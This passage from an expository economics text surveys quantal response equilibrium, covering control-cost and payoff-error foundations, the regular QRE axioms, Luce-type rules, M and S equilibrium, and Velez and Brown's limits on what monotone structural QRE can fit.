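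The rate of decline also affects play as the control cost approaches zero. Suppose that Column earns 2 from Left and 0 from Right, whatever Row does. Row earns 2 unless Bottom meets Right, which gives Row 0, so Top weakly dominates Bottom. With a small logarithmic cost, Column plays Right with probability of about c/2, so Bottom loses Row about 2 × c/2 = c on average. This loss shrinks at the same rate as the control cost, and in the limit Row plays Top only 62% of the time. With the entropy cost, Column's mistakes vanish so fast that Row has little reason to avoid Bottom, and Top's frequency tends to one half. Selten's theory allows only the equilibrium in which Row always plays Top.

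The game comes from van Damme and Weibull (2000), *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, which uses a closely related model. Players choose an intended strategy and a probability of slipping, and a slip leads to a draw from a fixed distribution over the actions. They reduce the probability of slipping until the effort of reducing it further equals the payoff at stake. Van Damme and Weibull report that Top's frequency tends to 3/4 when a slip is equally likely to produce either action. Their equation makes Row's loss from a slip twice what their definition implies, and correcting it gives 2/3, but their conclusion that Row does not fully control the choice even in the limit still holds.

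### From errors to costs and back

The logit rule comes from both an error distribution and a cost, which raises the question of how far the equivalence extends. In one direction it is complete. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, a paper mainly about learning in games, proved that a cost function lies behind additive errors of any distribution, provided that their density is positive everywhere and the choice probabilities are smooth in the payoffs. The choice probabilities are those that maximise

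Σ_j π_j p_j − V(p₁, …, p_n)

for some convex function V.

Hofbauer and Sandholm start from W(π), the average value of the highest sum of payoff and error, whose derivatives with respect to the payoffs π are the choice probabilities. They define V(p) as the Legendre transform of W, which is the largest value of Σ π_j p_j − W(π) over all π, and show that the probabilities p that maximise expected payoff minus V(p) are the original choice probabilities.

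The value −V(p) is the largest average error that a player can collect on the chosen action while choosing with frequencies p. The error on the chosen action is above zero on average, because a high error makes an action more likely to be chosen. With logit errors, λ = 1 and two equally good actions, a player who always takes the action with the higher sum of payoff and error collects an average error of ln 2, or 0.69, while one who takes the same action every time collects zero. A player who chooses more precisely gives up some of these favorable errors.

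In general V depends on all the probabilities jointly. Van Damme's cost is separable, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on one probability. (*Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) studies an analogous distinction for costs that fall on the probabilities within a lottery.) Fudenberg and colleagues worked out what separability implies for behaviour when an analyst sees the same person choose from several menus, or sets of available actions. The difference π_j − π_k is the same in every menu that contains actions j and k, so by the first-order condition f′(p_j) − f′(p_k) must be the same too. Equivalently, the ratio exp(f′(p_j))/exp(f′(p_k)) does not depend on which other actions are available.

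For logit, the plain probabilities already have this property, which is Luce's axiom. For the logarithmic cost with c = 1, the rescaled value is exp(−1/p). Fudenberg and colleagues prove the converse. If all probabilities are positive and the data include every menu of two or three actions, then a separable cost can account for the choices whenever a single rescaling works for every menu.

With only two actions, error models and separable control costs are almost equivalent. The first-order condition makes p₁ an increasing function of π₁ − π₂, and this function can serve as the cumulative distribution of the difference between two errors. The exception arises when f(0), the cost of never playing an action, is infinite, as van Damme requires. The matching error difference is then so widely spread that its average absolute size is infinite, and the zero-mean errors of structural QRE cannot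 produce it. The slow decline in the table's logarithmic column reflects this wide spread. An entropy cost is finite at zero and corresponds to errors that structural QRE allows.

With more actions, neither family contains the other, and Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in each direction. Suppose the errors are independent standard normals, which yields the probit rule, and good options are worth about 1.13 and poor ones 0. From a menu of two good options and one poor one, a person chooses a given good option 45.3% of the time and the poor one 9.5%. From a menu of one good option and six poor ones, the person chooses the good one 45.7% of the time and a given poor one 9.0%. The good option's probability is higher in the second menu, and the poor option's is lower. A separable cost rules this out because the rest of the menu affects an option's probability only through the single number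 μ, so changing the menu must move the probabilities of good and poor options in the same direction.

Their example of the opposite case uses the logarithmic cost with c = 1 and options worth 3, −1, 0 and 0. If only the first two are available, the person chooses the worst one, worth −1, 19.1% of the time. Adding one of the options worth 0 reduces this to 17.7%, and adding the other reduces it to 16.1%, so the second addition lowers the worst option's probability by more than the first. This cannot happen with additive errors because of their strong substitutability, since adding an option amounts to raising its payoff from an extremely low level. With the logarithmic cost, most of the first added option's probability comes from the best option. As the best option's probability falls, it becomes less responsive, so more of the second added option's probability has to come from the others.

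Hofbauer and Sandholm had already shown that with four or more actions no error distribution reproduces the logarithmic cost. Their proof also rests on strong substitutability. The second derivative of P_i with respect to π_j and π_k must be positive, but under the logarithmic cost it has the sign of

(P_i + P_j + P_k) Σ P_l² − Σ P_l³.

The expression is negative when a fourth action takes nearly all the probability. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, it is 0.156 − 0.346 = −0.19. With three actions, the first bracket equals 1 and the expression is always positive, so the argument requires a fourth action.

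The two families do share symmetric cross-effects, since in both the choice probabilities are derivatives of one function W. For a rule of the ratio form P_j = w(π_j)/Σ w(π_k), where w is increasing, symmetry requires w(π_j)w′(π_k) = w(π_k)w′(π_j) for all payoffs, so w′/w is constant and w is an exponential. Logit is therefore the only ratio rule that either errors or control costs can produce, as Hofbauer and Sandholm prove, and no control cost leads to Luce's original rule, in which w(π) = π.

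### Where the cost might come from

In the control-cost model, the player has to know every payoff exactly to decide how careful to be. The model therefore suits slips of execution, such as pressing the wrong key, better than mistakes of judgement, because a player who can solve the problem with control costs could more easily solve the same problem without them.

Some economists have derived the control cost from assumptions about effort. In Stahl's *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria* (1990), as van Damme describes it, a player who makes no effort plays all actions equally often, and the cost depends on how far the chosen mixture reduces entropy. If the cost is 1/λ per unit of reduction, the player's choices follow the logit rule. Mattsson and Weibull's *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000; revised version published 2002) assumes that a person must make an effort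 to bring about the desired outcome, and gives axioms for the disutility of that effort that lead to the logit rule as a special case.

In their approach the person starts from a default distribution r₁, …, r_n and pays for departing from it. When the cost is (1/λ) Σ p_j ln(p_j/r_j), the solution is

p_j = r_j exp(λπ_j) / Σ_k r_k exp(λπ_k).

With a uniform default, the control-cost choice rule is the ordinary logit rule. Otherwise, the person chooses as though (ln r_j)/λ were added to the payoff of each action j, where r_j is the action's default probability. With payoffs of 1 and 2 and λ = 1, the ordinary logit rule gives the worse action 27% of the time. If the default puts 80% on the worse action and 20% on the better one, the person chooses the worse action 60% of the time, so play is no longer payoff monotone.

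The default also changes how well off the person is. With additive logit errors, a person with two identical options worth 1 is better off by (ln 2)/λ than a person with one, because they can pick the option with the larger error. In the control-cost model, if the two options share the default weight equally, the person's payoff net of effort is 1 with one option or two. Mattsson and Weibull point to this normalisation as a difference from models with random errors.

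Fudenberg and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which people randomise on purpose. A person who is unsure how much they will like each option fears that the ones they neglect will turn out best. The model represents this fear as an imaginary opponent who adds a bonus to each option, trying to leave the person as badly off as possible, but is penalised for small bonuses. The opponent saves the largest bonuses for the options the person rarely picks, so the person spreads their choices across the options, with exactly the probabilities that a separable cost would produce. In support, Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva. Most subjects gave different answers to the same question asked several times in a row, even though they knew it would be repeated, and 29% paid to have a coin decide. Those experiments concern choices between lotteries rather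 than games, but errors of perception cannot easily explain why someone would pay for a coin toss.

The theory of rational inattention drops the assumption that the player knows the payoffs and makes learning about them costly. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that if a person can learn anything about the options at a cost of κ per unit of expected entropy reduction, the choice probabilities in each state of the world follow the tilted logit rule with λ = 1/κ. The default weight r_j is the overall frequency of option j, averaged over the states that the person thinks possible. It follows from the person's prior beliefs and the cost of information, so it needs no separate assumption. Adding a duplicate option does not change the probabilities of the other options, because the person can divide one weight between the two copies, so the model avoids the red-bus/blue-bus problem.

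For example, suppose that option A always pays 0, B pays 3 or −1 with equal chances, and κ = 1. The person does best by choosing B 76% of the time overall. They choose it 98% of the time when it pays 3 and 54% of the time when it pays −1, compared with 27% under the plain logit rule in the latter case. Checking thoroughly would cost more than the occasional loss, so the person leans towards the option that is better on average. An experimenter who looked only at the cases where B pays −1 would find a violation of payoff monotonicity, although the person used costly information optimally.

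## What does regular QRE require, and what does it leave open?

When a modeller explains noise by payoff errors or control costs, that explanation restricts the response function. In regular QRE, Goeree and colleagues do not explain the noise and allow any response function that meets four conditions.

### The four axioms

Suppose a player has expected payoffs π₁, …, π_n and chooses action j with probability P_j, which may depend on all the payoffs. The response function is regular if it satisfies these axioms:

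- Interiority: P_j > 0 for every action, whatever the payoffs.
- Continuity: P_j is a continuous and differentiable function of the payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising π_j and no other payoff raises P_j.
- Monotonicity: if π_j > π_k, then P_j > P_k.

Interiority excludes best response, which gives inferior actions zero probability, and Rosenthal's linear rule, which gives zero probability to actions that are bad enough. Continuity excludes rules whose choice probabilities jump when one action's payoff overtakes another's, as they do under best response with or without trembles.

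Neither responsiveness nor monotonicity implies the other. Monotonicity compares the probabilities of two actions at the same payoffs, and responsiveness compares the probability of one action before and after its payoff changes. The logit rule with a default distribution is responsive, but it is not monotone if the default favours a worse action strongly enough. A rule can also be monotone without being responsive. Suppose that a player with two actions follows the logit rule with precision 1/(1 + π₁² + π₂²), which falls as the payoffs grow in absolute value. The better action always has the higher probability, but if action 2 pays 0 and the payoff of action 1 rises from 1 to 3, the probability of action 1 falls from 62% to 57%.

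Continuity and monotonicity together make equally good actions equally likely. If π_j = π_k, a tiny increase in π_j makes P_j larger than P_k, and a tiny decrease makes P_j smaller than P_k. Since the probabilities change continuously with payoffs, they must be equal at the tie.

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) notes that additive errors satisfy the first three axioms if their density is positive everywhere. If the errors are also interchangeable, they satisfy the fourth. Van Damme's separable control costs lead to regular response functions too, if the cost function is smooth.

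A regular QRE is a set of choice probabilities that the players' regular response functions reproduce. The existence proof for the model with payoff errors also applies unchanged, because it requires only that the response functions be continuous.

### What monotonicity implies in matching pennies

The axioms exclude most of the possible outcomes in asymmetric matching pennies, even without a formula for the response function. With X = 9, Row's expected payoff is higher from Up than from Down when p, the probability of Left, exceeds 1/6. Column's expected payoff is higher from Left than from Right when q, the probability of Up, is below 1/2.

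If q were 1/2 or less, Left would be at least as good as Right for Column, so Column would play Left at least half the time. Up would then be the better action for Row, and q would have to exceed 1/2, which is a contradiction. So q is above 1/2, which makes Right better for Column and puts p below 1/2. Since Row plays Up more often than Down, Up must be the better action, so p is above 1/6.

In a unit square with p on one axis and q on the other, the possible equilibria fill a rectangle with sides of 1/3 and 1/2, or one sixth of the square's area. The logit, probit and logarithmic-cost solutions all lie inside it, and every other point inside is also a regular QRE for some pair of response functions. For example, Row plays Up 70% of the time and Column plays Left 40% of the time if Row follows a logit rule with λ = 0.30 and Column follows one with λ = 0.51.

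For any X above 1, the same argument gives a rectangle with area (X − 1)/(4X + 12), which is 11% at X = 4 and never more than 25%. At X = 1 the rectangle shrinks to a point, so in ordinary matching pennies every regular QRE has both players choosing each action half the time. For X = 0, Row must play Up less than half the time and Column must play Left between 1/2 and 2/3 of the time. The rectangles for X = 9 and X = 0 meet only at the corner where both probabilities are 1/2, so, as Goeree and colleagues point out, the predicted shift from one to the other holds even if the players' errors follow different distributions in the two games.

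The axioms can be just as strict with three actions. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* examines four games with three actions per player and proves that in one of them, both players choose each action a third of the time in every regular QRE, whatever their response functions.

So far, the argument has used only monotonicity and, at ties, continuity. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, explain why responsiveness adds no further restriction within a single game. We observe only one point on each player's response function, so we cannot tell whether the function rises.

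### The own-payoff effect

Responsiveness does matter when X changes and the players keep the same response functions. Goeree and colleagues use it to prove that Row then plays Up more often and Column plays Left less often as X rises.

A higher p raises Up's payoff, (X + 1)p − 1, and lowers Down's, 1 − 2p. Both changes make Up more likely, so q increases with p. For Column, a higher q lowers Left's payoff and raises Right's, so p decreases with q. The equilibrium is therefore unique, as it is with payoff errors.

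Suppose X rises but Row does not play Up more often. Column then plays Left at least as often as before. Up's payoff rises, because X is higher and p is positive and has not fallen, while Down's payoff does not rise. By responsiveness, Row plays Up more often, a contradiction. So q rises, and p falls because Column plays Left less often when q is higher.

This rules out some pairs of results even though each result is allowed on its own. Suppose that subjects play Up 90% and Left 35% of the time at X = 4, and Up 60% and Left 40% at X = 9. Each outcome lies inside its rectangle. But no regular response function fits both games, because Row plays Up much less often at X = 9 even though Up's payoff rises from 0.75 to 3 and Down's falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

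### Errors that grow with payoffs

Goeree and colleagues think that people misjudge large payoffs by more than small ones, which additive errors do not allow. One way to make errors grow with the payoffs is to multiply the two. Suppose that all payoffs are positive and that the player picks the action with the largest product π_jη_j, where η_j is a positive random error. The largest product also has the largest logarithm, so the player in effect compares

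r ln π_j + r ln η_j

for any positive number r. If the terms r ln η_j are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, this is the logit model with ln π_j in place of π_j and r in place of λ. Since exp(r ln π_j) = π_j^r, the choice probabilities follow the power rule:

P_j = π_j^r / Σ_k π_k^r.

Luce's original rule is the case r = 1. A larger r means more precise choice. The table shows how often a player chooses the worse of two options under logit and under Luce's rule, with λ = 0.69 so that the rules agree in the first row.

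| Payoffs | Logit | Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 and 20 | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| 101 and 102 | 33.3% | 49.8% |

Choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the payoffs under logit, and only on their ratio under the power rule. Goeree and colleagues report that the power rule does better when stakes range from a few dollars to several hundred.

The power rule can't handle the negative payoffs in matching pennies. An experimenter could add 2 to every payoff, and at X = 9 Luce's rule would then predict Up 70% of the time and Left 40%. Adding 10 instead would change the prediction to 58% and 49%, because the differences between payoffs would be smaller relative to the payoffs themselves. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to decide what counts as part of the payoff, such as whether to include a participation fee.

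The generalised Luce rule allows negative payoffs:

P_j = g(π_j/μ) / Σ_k g(π_k/μ),

where μ > 0 sets the amount of noise and g is any positive, strictly increasing function. If g is also smooth, all four axioms hold. An exponential g gives logit, the only case that additive errors or control costs can also produce. One example is g(x) = x + √(x² + 1), which is close to e^x for small x and to 2x for large x. A player with this function behaves much like a logit player when the payoffs are small and like a Luce player when they are large. With μ = 1 and X = 9, the equilibrium has Up at 73% and Left at 29%.

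In every generalised Luce rule, improving one action makes all the others less likely. The axioms do not require even this. Goeree and colleagues construct a regular response function for three actions in which P_j is proportional to

exp(π_j) / (1 + the sum of the squares of the other two payoffs).

Monotonicity follows from the ratio P₁/P₂ = h(π₁)/h(π₂), where h(x) = e^x(1 + x² + π₃²). The derivative of h is e^x[(1 + x)² + π₃²], which is never negative and is zero at one point at most. So h is strictly increasing, and the better of the two actions is more likely. Raising π₁ also raises P₁ relative to both P₂ and P₃, which gives responsiveness.

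With π₁ = 1 and π₂ = 0, the probabilities are as follows.

| π₃ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 72.4% | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| −0.5 | 74.4% | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| 0 | 73.1% | 13.4% | 13.4% |

Raising the payoff of action 3 from −1 to −0.5 makes action 1 more likely and action 2 less likely. Neither additive errors nor separable control costs can produce this effect. The formula has no psychological rationale, and Goeree and colleagues use it only to show how much the axioms permit.

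### The price of generality

The axioms rarely connect behaviour in one game with behaviour in another. Responsiveness applies when one action's payoff rises and the others' do not, or the reverse. If all payoffs rise together, it usually does not restrict the choice probabilities. For example, a player who takes the worse action 1% of the time when the payoffs are 1 and 2 could take it 49% or 0.01% of the time when they are 101 and 102. Some generalised Luce rule would fit either pattern.

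In matching pennies with 2 added to every payoff, suppose subjects play Up 70% of the time and Left 40% of the time at X = 9. Logit with a separate λ for each player fits this exactly, and Luce's rule fits it closely. If another 8 is added to every payoff, logit predicts no change and Luce's rule predicts 58% Up and 49% Left, while the regular QRE axioms still allow any point in the rectangle.

Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, ran an experiment of this kind with five matching pennies games. They added constants to the payoffs that left the difference between a player's two expected payoffs unchanged, so Nash equilibrium and logit QRE with a fixed λ each predict the same play in all five games. Subjects' choices differed from game to game, but the averages all lay in the region that monotonicity allows, which again covers a sixth of all outcomes. The experiment therefore counts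 against any fixed response function based only on payoff differences, but not against the axioms.

Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, object to how researchers use this freedom. They argue that researchers choose the response function after seeing the data. The chosen function makes a point prediction, so it looks very precise, although it came from a large set of functions whose predictions together cover a wide area.

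According to Friedman and Mauersberger, regular QRE makes weak predictions in many games and economists rarely use it in applications. One remedy is their symmetric QRE, which adds the axioms that players with the same number of actions share one response function, that only payoff differences matter, and that the labels of the actions do not. In a game with two actions each, these axioms imply that the player whose actions differ more in expected payoff chooses the better action more often.

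In the running example at X = 9, the stakes are 12p − 2 for Row and 4q − 2 for Column. If Row plays Up 60% of the time (q = 0.6) and Column plays Left 20% of the time (p = 0.2), both stakes are 0.4, yet Column takes the better action 80% of the time and Row only 60%. This outcome is a regular QRE but not a symmetric one. The extra axioms reduce the allowed area from 17% to about 10% of all outcomes. They also make it possible to find one logit equilibrium without a numerical search. The stakes are equal when q = 3p, and the players take the better action equally often when q = 1 − p, so both conditions hold at q = 3/4 and p = 1/4. Each player then has 1 at stake and takes the better action three times in four, which is the logit solution for λ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

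Friedman and Mauersberger also develop a version for payoff ratios, which covers Luce's rule, so a researcher still has to choose between payoff differences and payoff ratios. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) gives axioms that only logit QRE satisfies, and these apply to the solution of a game rather than to the response function.

### Sets in place of functions

Goeree and Louis drop the response function in their M equilibrium, which consists of a set of choice probabilities and a set of beliefs. Players choose an action more often if it has a higher expected payoff given their beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, but they must rank each player's actions in the same order as the true choice probabilities do.

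At X = 9, the choice set in matching pennies is the familiar rectangle, but the belief set is larger. Row may hold any belief that gives Left a probability above 1/6, and Column any belief that gives Up a probability above 1/2. Together these cover 5/12 of all possible pairs of beliefs. If Column plays Left 40% of the time and Row expects 90%, Row's belief is far off, but Up is the better choice at both probabilities.

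Goeree and Louis prove that, apart from borderline cases, choice probabilities belong to an M equilibrium exactly when they are a regular QRE for some response function. The whole set is also easier to find than any one QRE, because a finite number of inequalities describes it. The set shrinks quickly as games grow. A player with three actions can rank them in six ways, and only a sixth of that player's mixed strategies match any one ranking. With three such players, each choice set therefore covers at most 1/216 of all combinations of mixed strategies, and all the choice sets together cover at most a sixth. Goeree, Holt and colleagues propose another set-valued concept that does not need a functional form in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*.

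Without the function, the own-payoff theorem no longer holds. M equilibrium allows Row to play Up 90% of the time at X = 4 and 60% at X = 9, because each game has its own set. The sets can also be implausibly large. In Goeree and García-Pola's example, one action pays $10 and the other pays nothing, and M equilibrium allows people to take the $10 as little as 51% of the time.

Their second objection concerns monotonicity. They had subjects play a symmetric game with actions R, B and Y. The table below gives a player's own payoffs, with the opponent's action along the top.

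| | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| **B** | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **Y** | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Here R pays more than B only if opponents play Y more than B, B pays more than Y only if they play R more than Y, and R pays more than Y only if they play R more than B. No unequal frequencies rank the actions in the same order as the payoffs they produce, so in every symmetric regular QRE players choose each action a third of the time. Subjects played R 14% of the time, B 38% and Y 48%. Against those frequencies Y earns 66, R 61 and B 59, so subjects chose the worst action, B, more than twice as often as the second best, R.

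Goeree and García-Pola's S equilibrium therefore weakens the ranking requirement. The best action must be the most frequent, and any action that is not best must be played less than ε times as often as the best action, where ε is between 0 and 1 and may differ from game to game. Beliefs need only identify the best action correctly, and the inferior actions can be in any order.

The parameter ε also limits the size of the S equilibrium set. In matching pennies at X = 9, the set approaches the regular QRE rectangle as ε approaches 1. With ε = 1/2, the probability of Up must exceed 2/3 and the probability of Left must lie between 1/6 and 1/3, so the set covers 1/18 of all outcomes. Below ε = 1/5, only the Nash equilibrium remains. But in the game with R, B and Y, the estimate of ε reached its upper limit of 1, and even then the average play in one of the two sessions fell outside the set.

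## Which patterns of play can each model produce in a single game?

A model's empirical content is the set of outcomes it can produce for some choice of its errors, costs or response functions. In asymmetric matching pennies with X = 9, for example, regular QRE can produce one sixth of all possible outcomes. In a single game with fixed payoffs, the empirical content of structural QRE depends almost entirely on what the modeller assumes about the errors.

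### Unrestricted errors fit any play

Suppose a player's observed choice frequencies are p₁, …, p_n, all positive. Let the player's payoff errors consist of a bonus B that goes to one action before each choice, with action j receiving it with probability p_j. Subtracting p_jB from the error on each action j gives every error a mean of zero. If B is large enough compared with the payoffs, the player always takes the action with the bonus and so chooses action j with probability p_j. If every player has such errors, smoothed slightly so that they have a density, the observed frequencies are a structural QRE, whatever the payoffs are.

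Errors tailored in this way are implausible, but Haile and colleagues prove that sensible-looking restrictions on the errors still let QRE produce almost any pattern of play. In any finite game, any choice probabilities that give every action a positive probability are a QRE for some errors that are independent across each player's actions. They are also a QRE for some errors that have the same distribution for all of a player's actions but may be correlated.

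The proof treats each player separately. The other players' observed frequencies fix a player's expected payoffs, so it is enough to find errors that turn those payoffs into the player's own frequencies. Suppose that in matching pennies with X = 9, Up and Left are each played 40% of the time, which Rosenthal's rule could not fit for any positive t. Row earns 3 from Up and 0.2 from Down, yet plays Down 60% of the time. Let λ = 1, and let the errors be independent:

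- The error on Down is +4 with probability 0.6 and −6 with probability 0.4, so it averages zero.
- The error on Up is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

The sum for Down is then 4.2 or −5.8, and the sum for Up is 4 or 2. Row chooses Down exactly when Down's error is positive, which happens 60% of the time. The same construction with smaller numbers works for Column, who earns 0.2 from Left and −0.2 from Right but plays Right 60% of the time.

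Haile and colleagues give both errors the same distribution by using the dial described earlier, on which one error sits a fixed distance further round than the other. Row's dial can have length 7.5, with Down's error a distance of 3 further round than Up's. On 60% of the dial, Down's error exceeds Up's by 3, enough to overcome Up's advantage of 2.8, so Row plays Down. On the other 40%, Down's error is lower by 4.5, so Row plays Up. Changing the length of the dial produces any other frequency of Down.

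Repeating the experiment does not help, because more data from the same game would only give more precise estimates of frequencies that the model could have fitted anyway. Haile and colleagues also conclude that if every payoff matrix is compatible with every pattern of play, researchers who do not know the payoffs can learn nothing about them by observing play in one game.

The theorem does not cover errors that are both independent and identically distributed. Such errors are interchangeable, so play must be payoff monotone. The logit rule with one λ for all players is stricter, since in most games its equilibria lie on a few curves, like the path that matching pennies follows as λ rises. How strongly a good fit supports such a model depends on how much these added assumptions rule out, which varies from game to game. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the range of possible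 QRE outcomes for the game before interpreting a fit.

### With two actions, monotone models coincide

If every player has two actions, monotone structural QRE, the control-cost model and regular QRE all have the same empirical content. Suppose that a player's better action pays d more than the other and that the player chooses it with probability P, where P is between 1/2 and 1. The logit rule reproduces this choice if

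λ = ln(P/(1 − P)) / d,

and the logarithmic control cost reproduces it if

c = d / (1/(1 − P) − 1/P).

Both numbers are positive whenever d is positive and P exceeds 1/2. If the two actions tie, all the models give P = 1/2 for every parameter value.

When X = 9, logit with a separate λ for each player can fit an outcome in which Row plays Up 70% of the time and Column plays Left 40% of the time. The logarithmic cost fits the same outcome with c = 1.47 for Row and c = 0.96 for Column, and it can also fit every other outcome inside the rectangle that monotonicity allows. The frequencies from one session of matching pennies therefore cannot show whether players misjudge payoffs or save effort, as long as each player may have a separate parameter.

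Goeree and colleagues knew in 2005 that the structural and regular models coincide in this case, and asked whether they still do when a player has more actions. Velez and Brown (2023) answer in *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium* that the models do not.

### Where payoff errors fall short

Velez and Brown's counterexample is a very simple game. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

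| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 100, 100 | 101, 0 |
| **Middle** | 100, 100 | 102, 0 |
| **High** | 100, 100 | 104, 0 |

Column earns 100 from Left and nothing from Right, whatever Row does. If Column always plays Left, Row is indifferent among all three actions. If Column plays Right with a small probability r, Row's expected payoffs are 100 + r, 100 + 2r and 100 + 4r. Payoff monotonicity then requires Row to play High most often and Low least often.

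Suppose Column plays Left 99% of the time and Row plays Low, Middle and High with probabilities 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62. These probabilities are payoff monotone. Velez and Brown also find them plausible, because Column loses 100 by making a mistake while Row loses at most 0.03. Column therefore has far more reason to be careful than Row does.

The logit rule cannot produce it for any λ. The rule makes Middle k = exp(λr) times as likely as Low, and High k² times as likely as Middle, so the probabilities of Low, Middle and High are in the proportions 1 : k : k³. The probability of Middle is therefore k/(1 + k + k³), which equals 1/3 at k = 1 and falls as k rises. If Row plays Middle about 12 times as often as Low, as in the example, the logit rule predicts that Row plays High more than 99% of the time.

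Other errors do no better if they are interchangeable. To see why, we can subtract 100 from each payoff and set λ = 1, which only fixes the scale. Only the differences between the three errors matter, so we can write them as 0, x and y, with 0 < x < y. If the errors are interchangeable, the six ways of assigning these values to the actions are equally likely.

| Error on Low | Error on Middle | Error on High | Does Row choose Middle? |
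|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | y | never |
| x | 0 | y | never |
| y | 0 | x | never |
| x | y | 0 | if y > 2r |
| 0 | y | x | if y − x > 2r |
| y | x | 0 | only if y − x < r |

Middle cannot win in both of the last two cases, because y − x cannot be both above 2r and below r. Middle therefore wins on at most two of the six faces, whatever x and y are, so its total probability is at most 1/3. This limit also holds for a population of players with different interchangeable errors, because the average of numbers that are at most 1/3 is also at most 1/3.

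Row can reach the cap of 1/3 on Middle. Suppose that Row overlooks one action at random each time, which is like giving that action a very large negative error, and takes the best of the other two. Row then plays High two-thirds of the time, Middle one-third of the time and Low never. Payoff monotonicity allows Middle any frequency below 1/2, but interchangeable errors cannot raise it above 1/3. By volume, a third of the payoff-monotone outcomes in this game have Middle above 1/3, so interchangeable errors miss at least that share.

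### The general theorem

Velez and Brown show that the cap holds for any errors that produce payoff-monotone play whatever the payoffs are. These include some errors that are not interchangeable.

The favourite is the action with the largest error. If all three payoffs were equal, monotone play would give each action probability 1/3, so each action must be the favourite a third of the time. In the actual game, Middle loses to High the cases in which Middle is the favourite but High's error is less than 2r behind. Middle gains some of the cases in which Low is the favourite but Middle's error is less than r behind.

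Monotone play at two other sets of payoffs shows that the gains cannot exceed the losses:

- If Low and Middle tied and High paid 2r more, Low and Middle would have to be equally frequent. High must therefore come within 2r of a favourite Low as often as it comes within 2r of a favourite Middle.
- If Middle and High tied and Low paid r less, Middle and High would have to be equally frequent. Middle must therefore overtake a favourite Low as often as High does, and High can do so only when it is within r of Low.

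Being within r of Low is no more likely than being within 2r, so Middle gains no more probability than it loses and is played with probability at most 1/3.

The general theorem applies to any set of players and actions in which at least one player has three or more actions. For some payoffs in such a game, monotone structural QRE cannot generate all payoff-monotone play. Some of the play it misses is close to a Nash equilibrium, so the problem remains even if players must be nearly rational. Velez and Brown's example with K actions has one bad action, one very good one and K − 2 equally good ones in between. Monotone structural QRE can give each of the middle actions a probability of at most 1/K. The theorem does not show that monotone structural QRE misses payoff-monotone play in every game, or determine which payoff-monotone outcomes it can produce in general.

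Velez and Brown call this a paradox. Unrestricted structural QRE can fit (0.03, 0.35, 0.62), for instance with the bonus errors described above. But the same errors would produce the same frequencies in a game where Low paid slightly more than High, and play there would not be monotone. A modeller who rules out all errors that could lead to non-monotone play therefore also rules out some monotone play. If subjects play this way, a model with monotone errors is misspecified, and its estimates of λ are hard to interpret.

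### Fitting the same play with control costs

Control costs have no such limit. Row's payoffs are 100.01, 100.02 and 100.04, so by the first-order condition the slope of Row's cost function has to rise by 0.01 between the probabilities 0.03 and 0.35, and by 0.02 between 0.35 and 0.62. These slopes are enough:

| Probability | Slope of Row's cost function |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.04 |
| 0.35 | −0.03 |
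| 0.62 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives a slope that rises throughout, so the cost function is strictly convex. A straight line in the slope is a quadratic in the cost itself. If a and b are neighbouring probabilities with slopes m_a and m_b, then the cost at a probability y between them is

f(y) = f(b) + m_b(y − b) + (m_b − m_a)(y − b)² / (2(b − a)).

These pieces form a quadratic spline. With f(1) = 0, they determine the cost down to a probability of 0.03. Below that, any convex curve that joins smoothly and rises to infinity at 0 works, such as a constant minus 0.0012 ln p. For Column, who gives up 100 one time in a hundred, the cost −1.01 ln p works. The slope of the spline has kinks, so the cost function lacks the second derivative that van Damme assumed, but Velez and Brown show that his results hold without it.

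The construction works for every interior payoff-monotone outcome in every finite game. Better actions have higher probabilities, and a convex cost has a higher slope at higher probabilities, so the slopes needed to match the payoffs are always in the right order. A player with n actions needs only n − 1 slope differences, one for each step in the ranking.

In a single game, the control-cost model and regular QRE can both produce all interior, payoff-monotone patterns of play, and no others. Control costs lead to regular response functions, so regular QRE can produce every pattern that the control-cost model can. Regular QRE can't produce any others because every regular QRE is interior and payoff monotone. Monotone structural QRE can produce the same patterns when every player has two actions, but for some payoffs it can produce fewer when a player has three.

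This advantage of control costs depends on unusual cost functions. With the logarithmic, entropy and quadratic costs, the slope rises at a constant or falling rate as the probability grows. Write L, M and H for Row's probabilities of Low, Middle and High. High leads Middle by twice as much as Middle leads Low, so

f′(M) = (2f′(L) + f′(H)) / 3.

If the slope rises at a constant or falling rate, this implies that M is at most (2L + H)/3. Since the probabilities sum to 1, 4M is at most 1 + L, and because L is less than M, M is below 1/3. All three standard costs therefore have the same cap as payoff errors. The spline avoids it because its slope rises more than twice as fast between 0.35 and 0.62 as between 0.03 and 0.35. It is hard to think of a reason to assume that effort works this way, other than to fit the data.

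Fitting a new spline to each game tells a researcher nothing about the next one, because the spline has as many free slopes as the data have frequencies. Suppose the payoff of 104 falls to 103. Column's payoffs do not change, so Column still plays Right 1% of the time. If Row keeps the spline above, the model predicts that Row plays Low 10%, Middle 38% and High 52% of the time. But other cost functions fit the first game just as well, because the data fix the slope at only three points. Depending on the cost function's shape between those points, the predicted frequency of Low in the second game can be anywhere from 3% to 30%. If the cost function may also change between games, any payoff-monotone outcome is possible.

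### Vanishing noise and empirical equilibrium

The models also differ in which Nash equilibria they can approach as the noise disappears. This matters in games with many Nash equilibria, some of which look implausible. Velez and Brown work through a game with two actions each:

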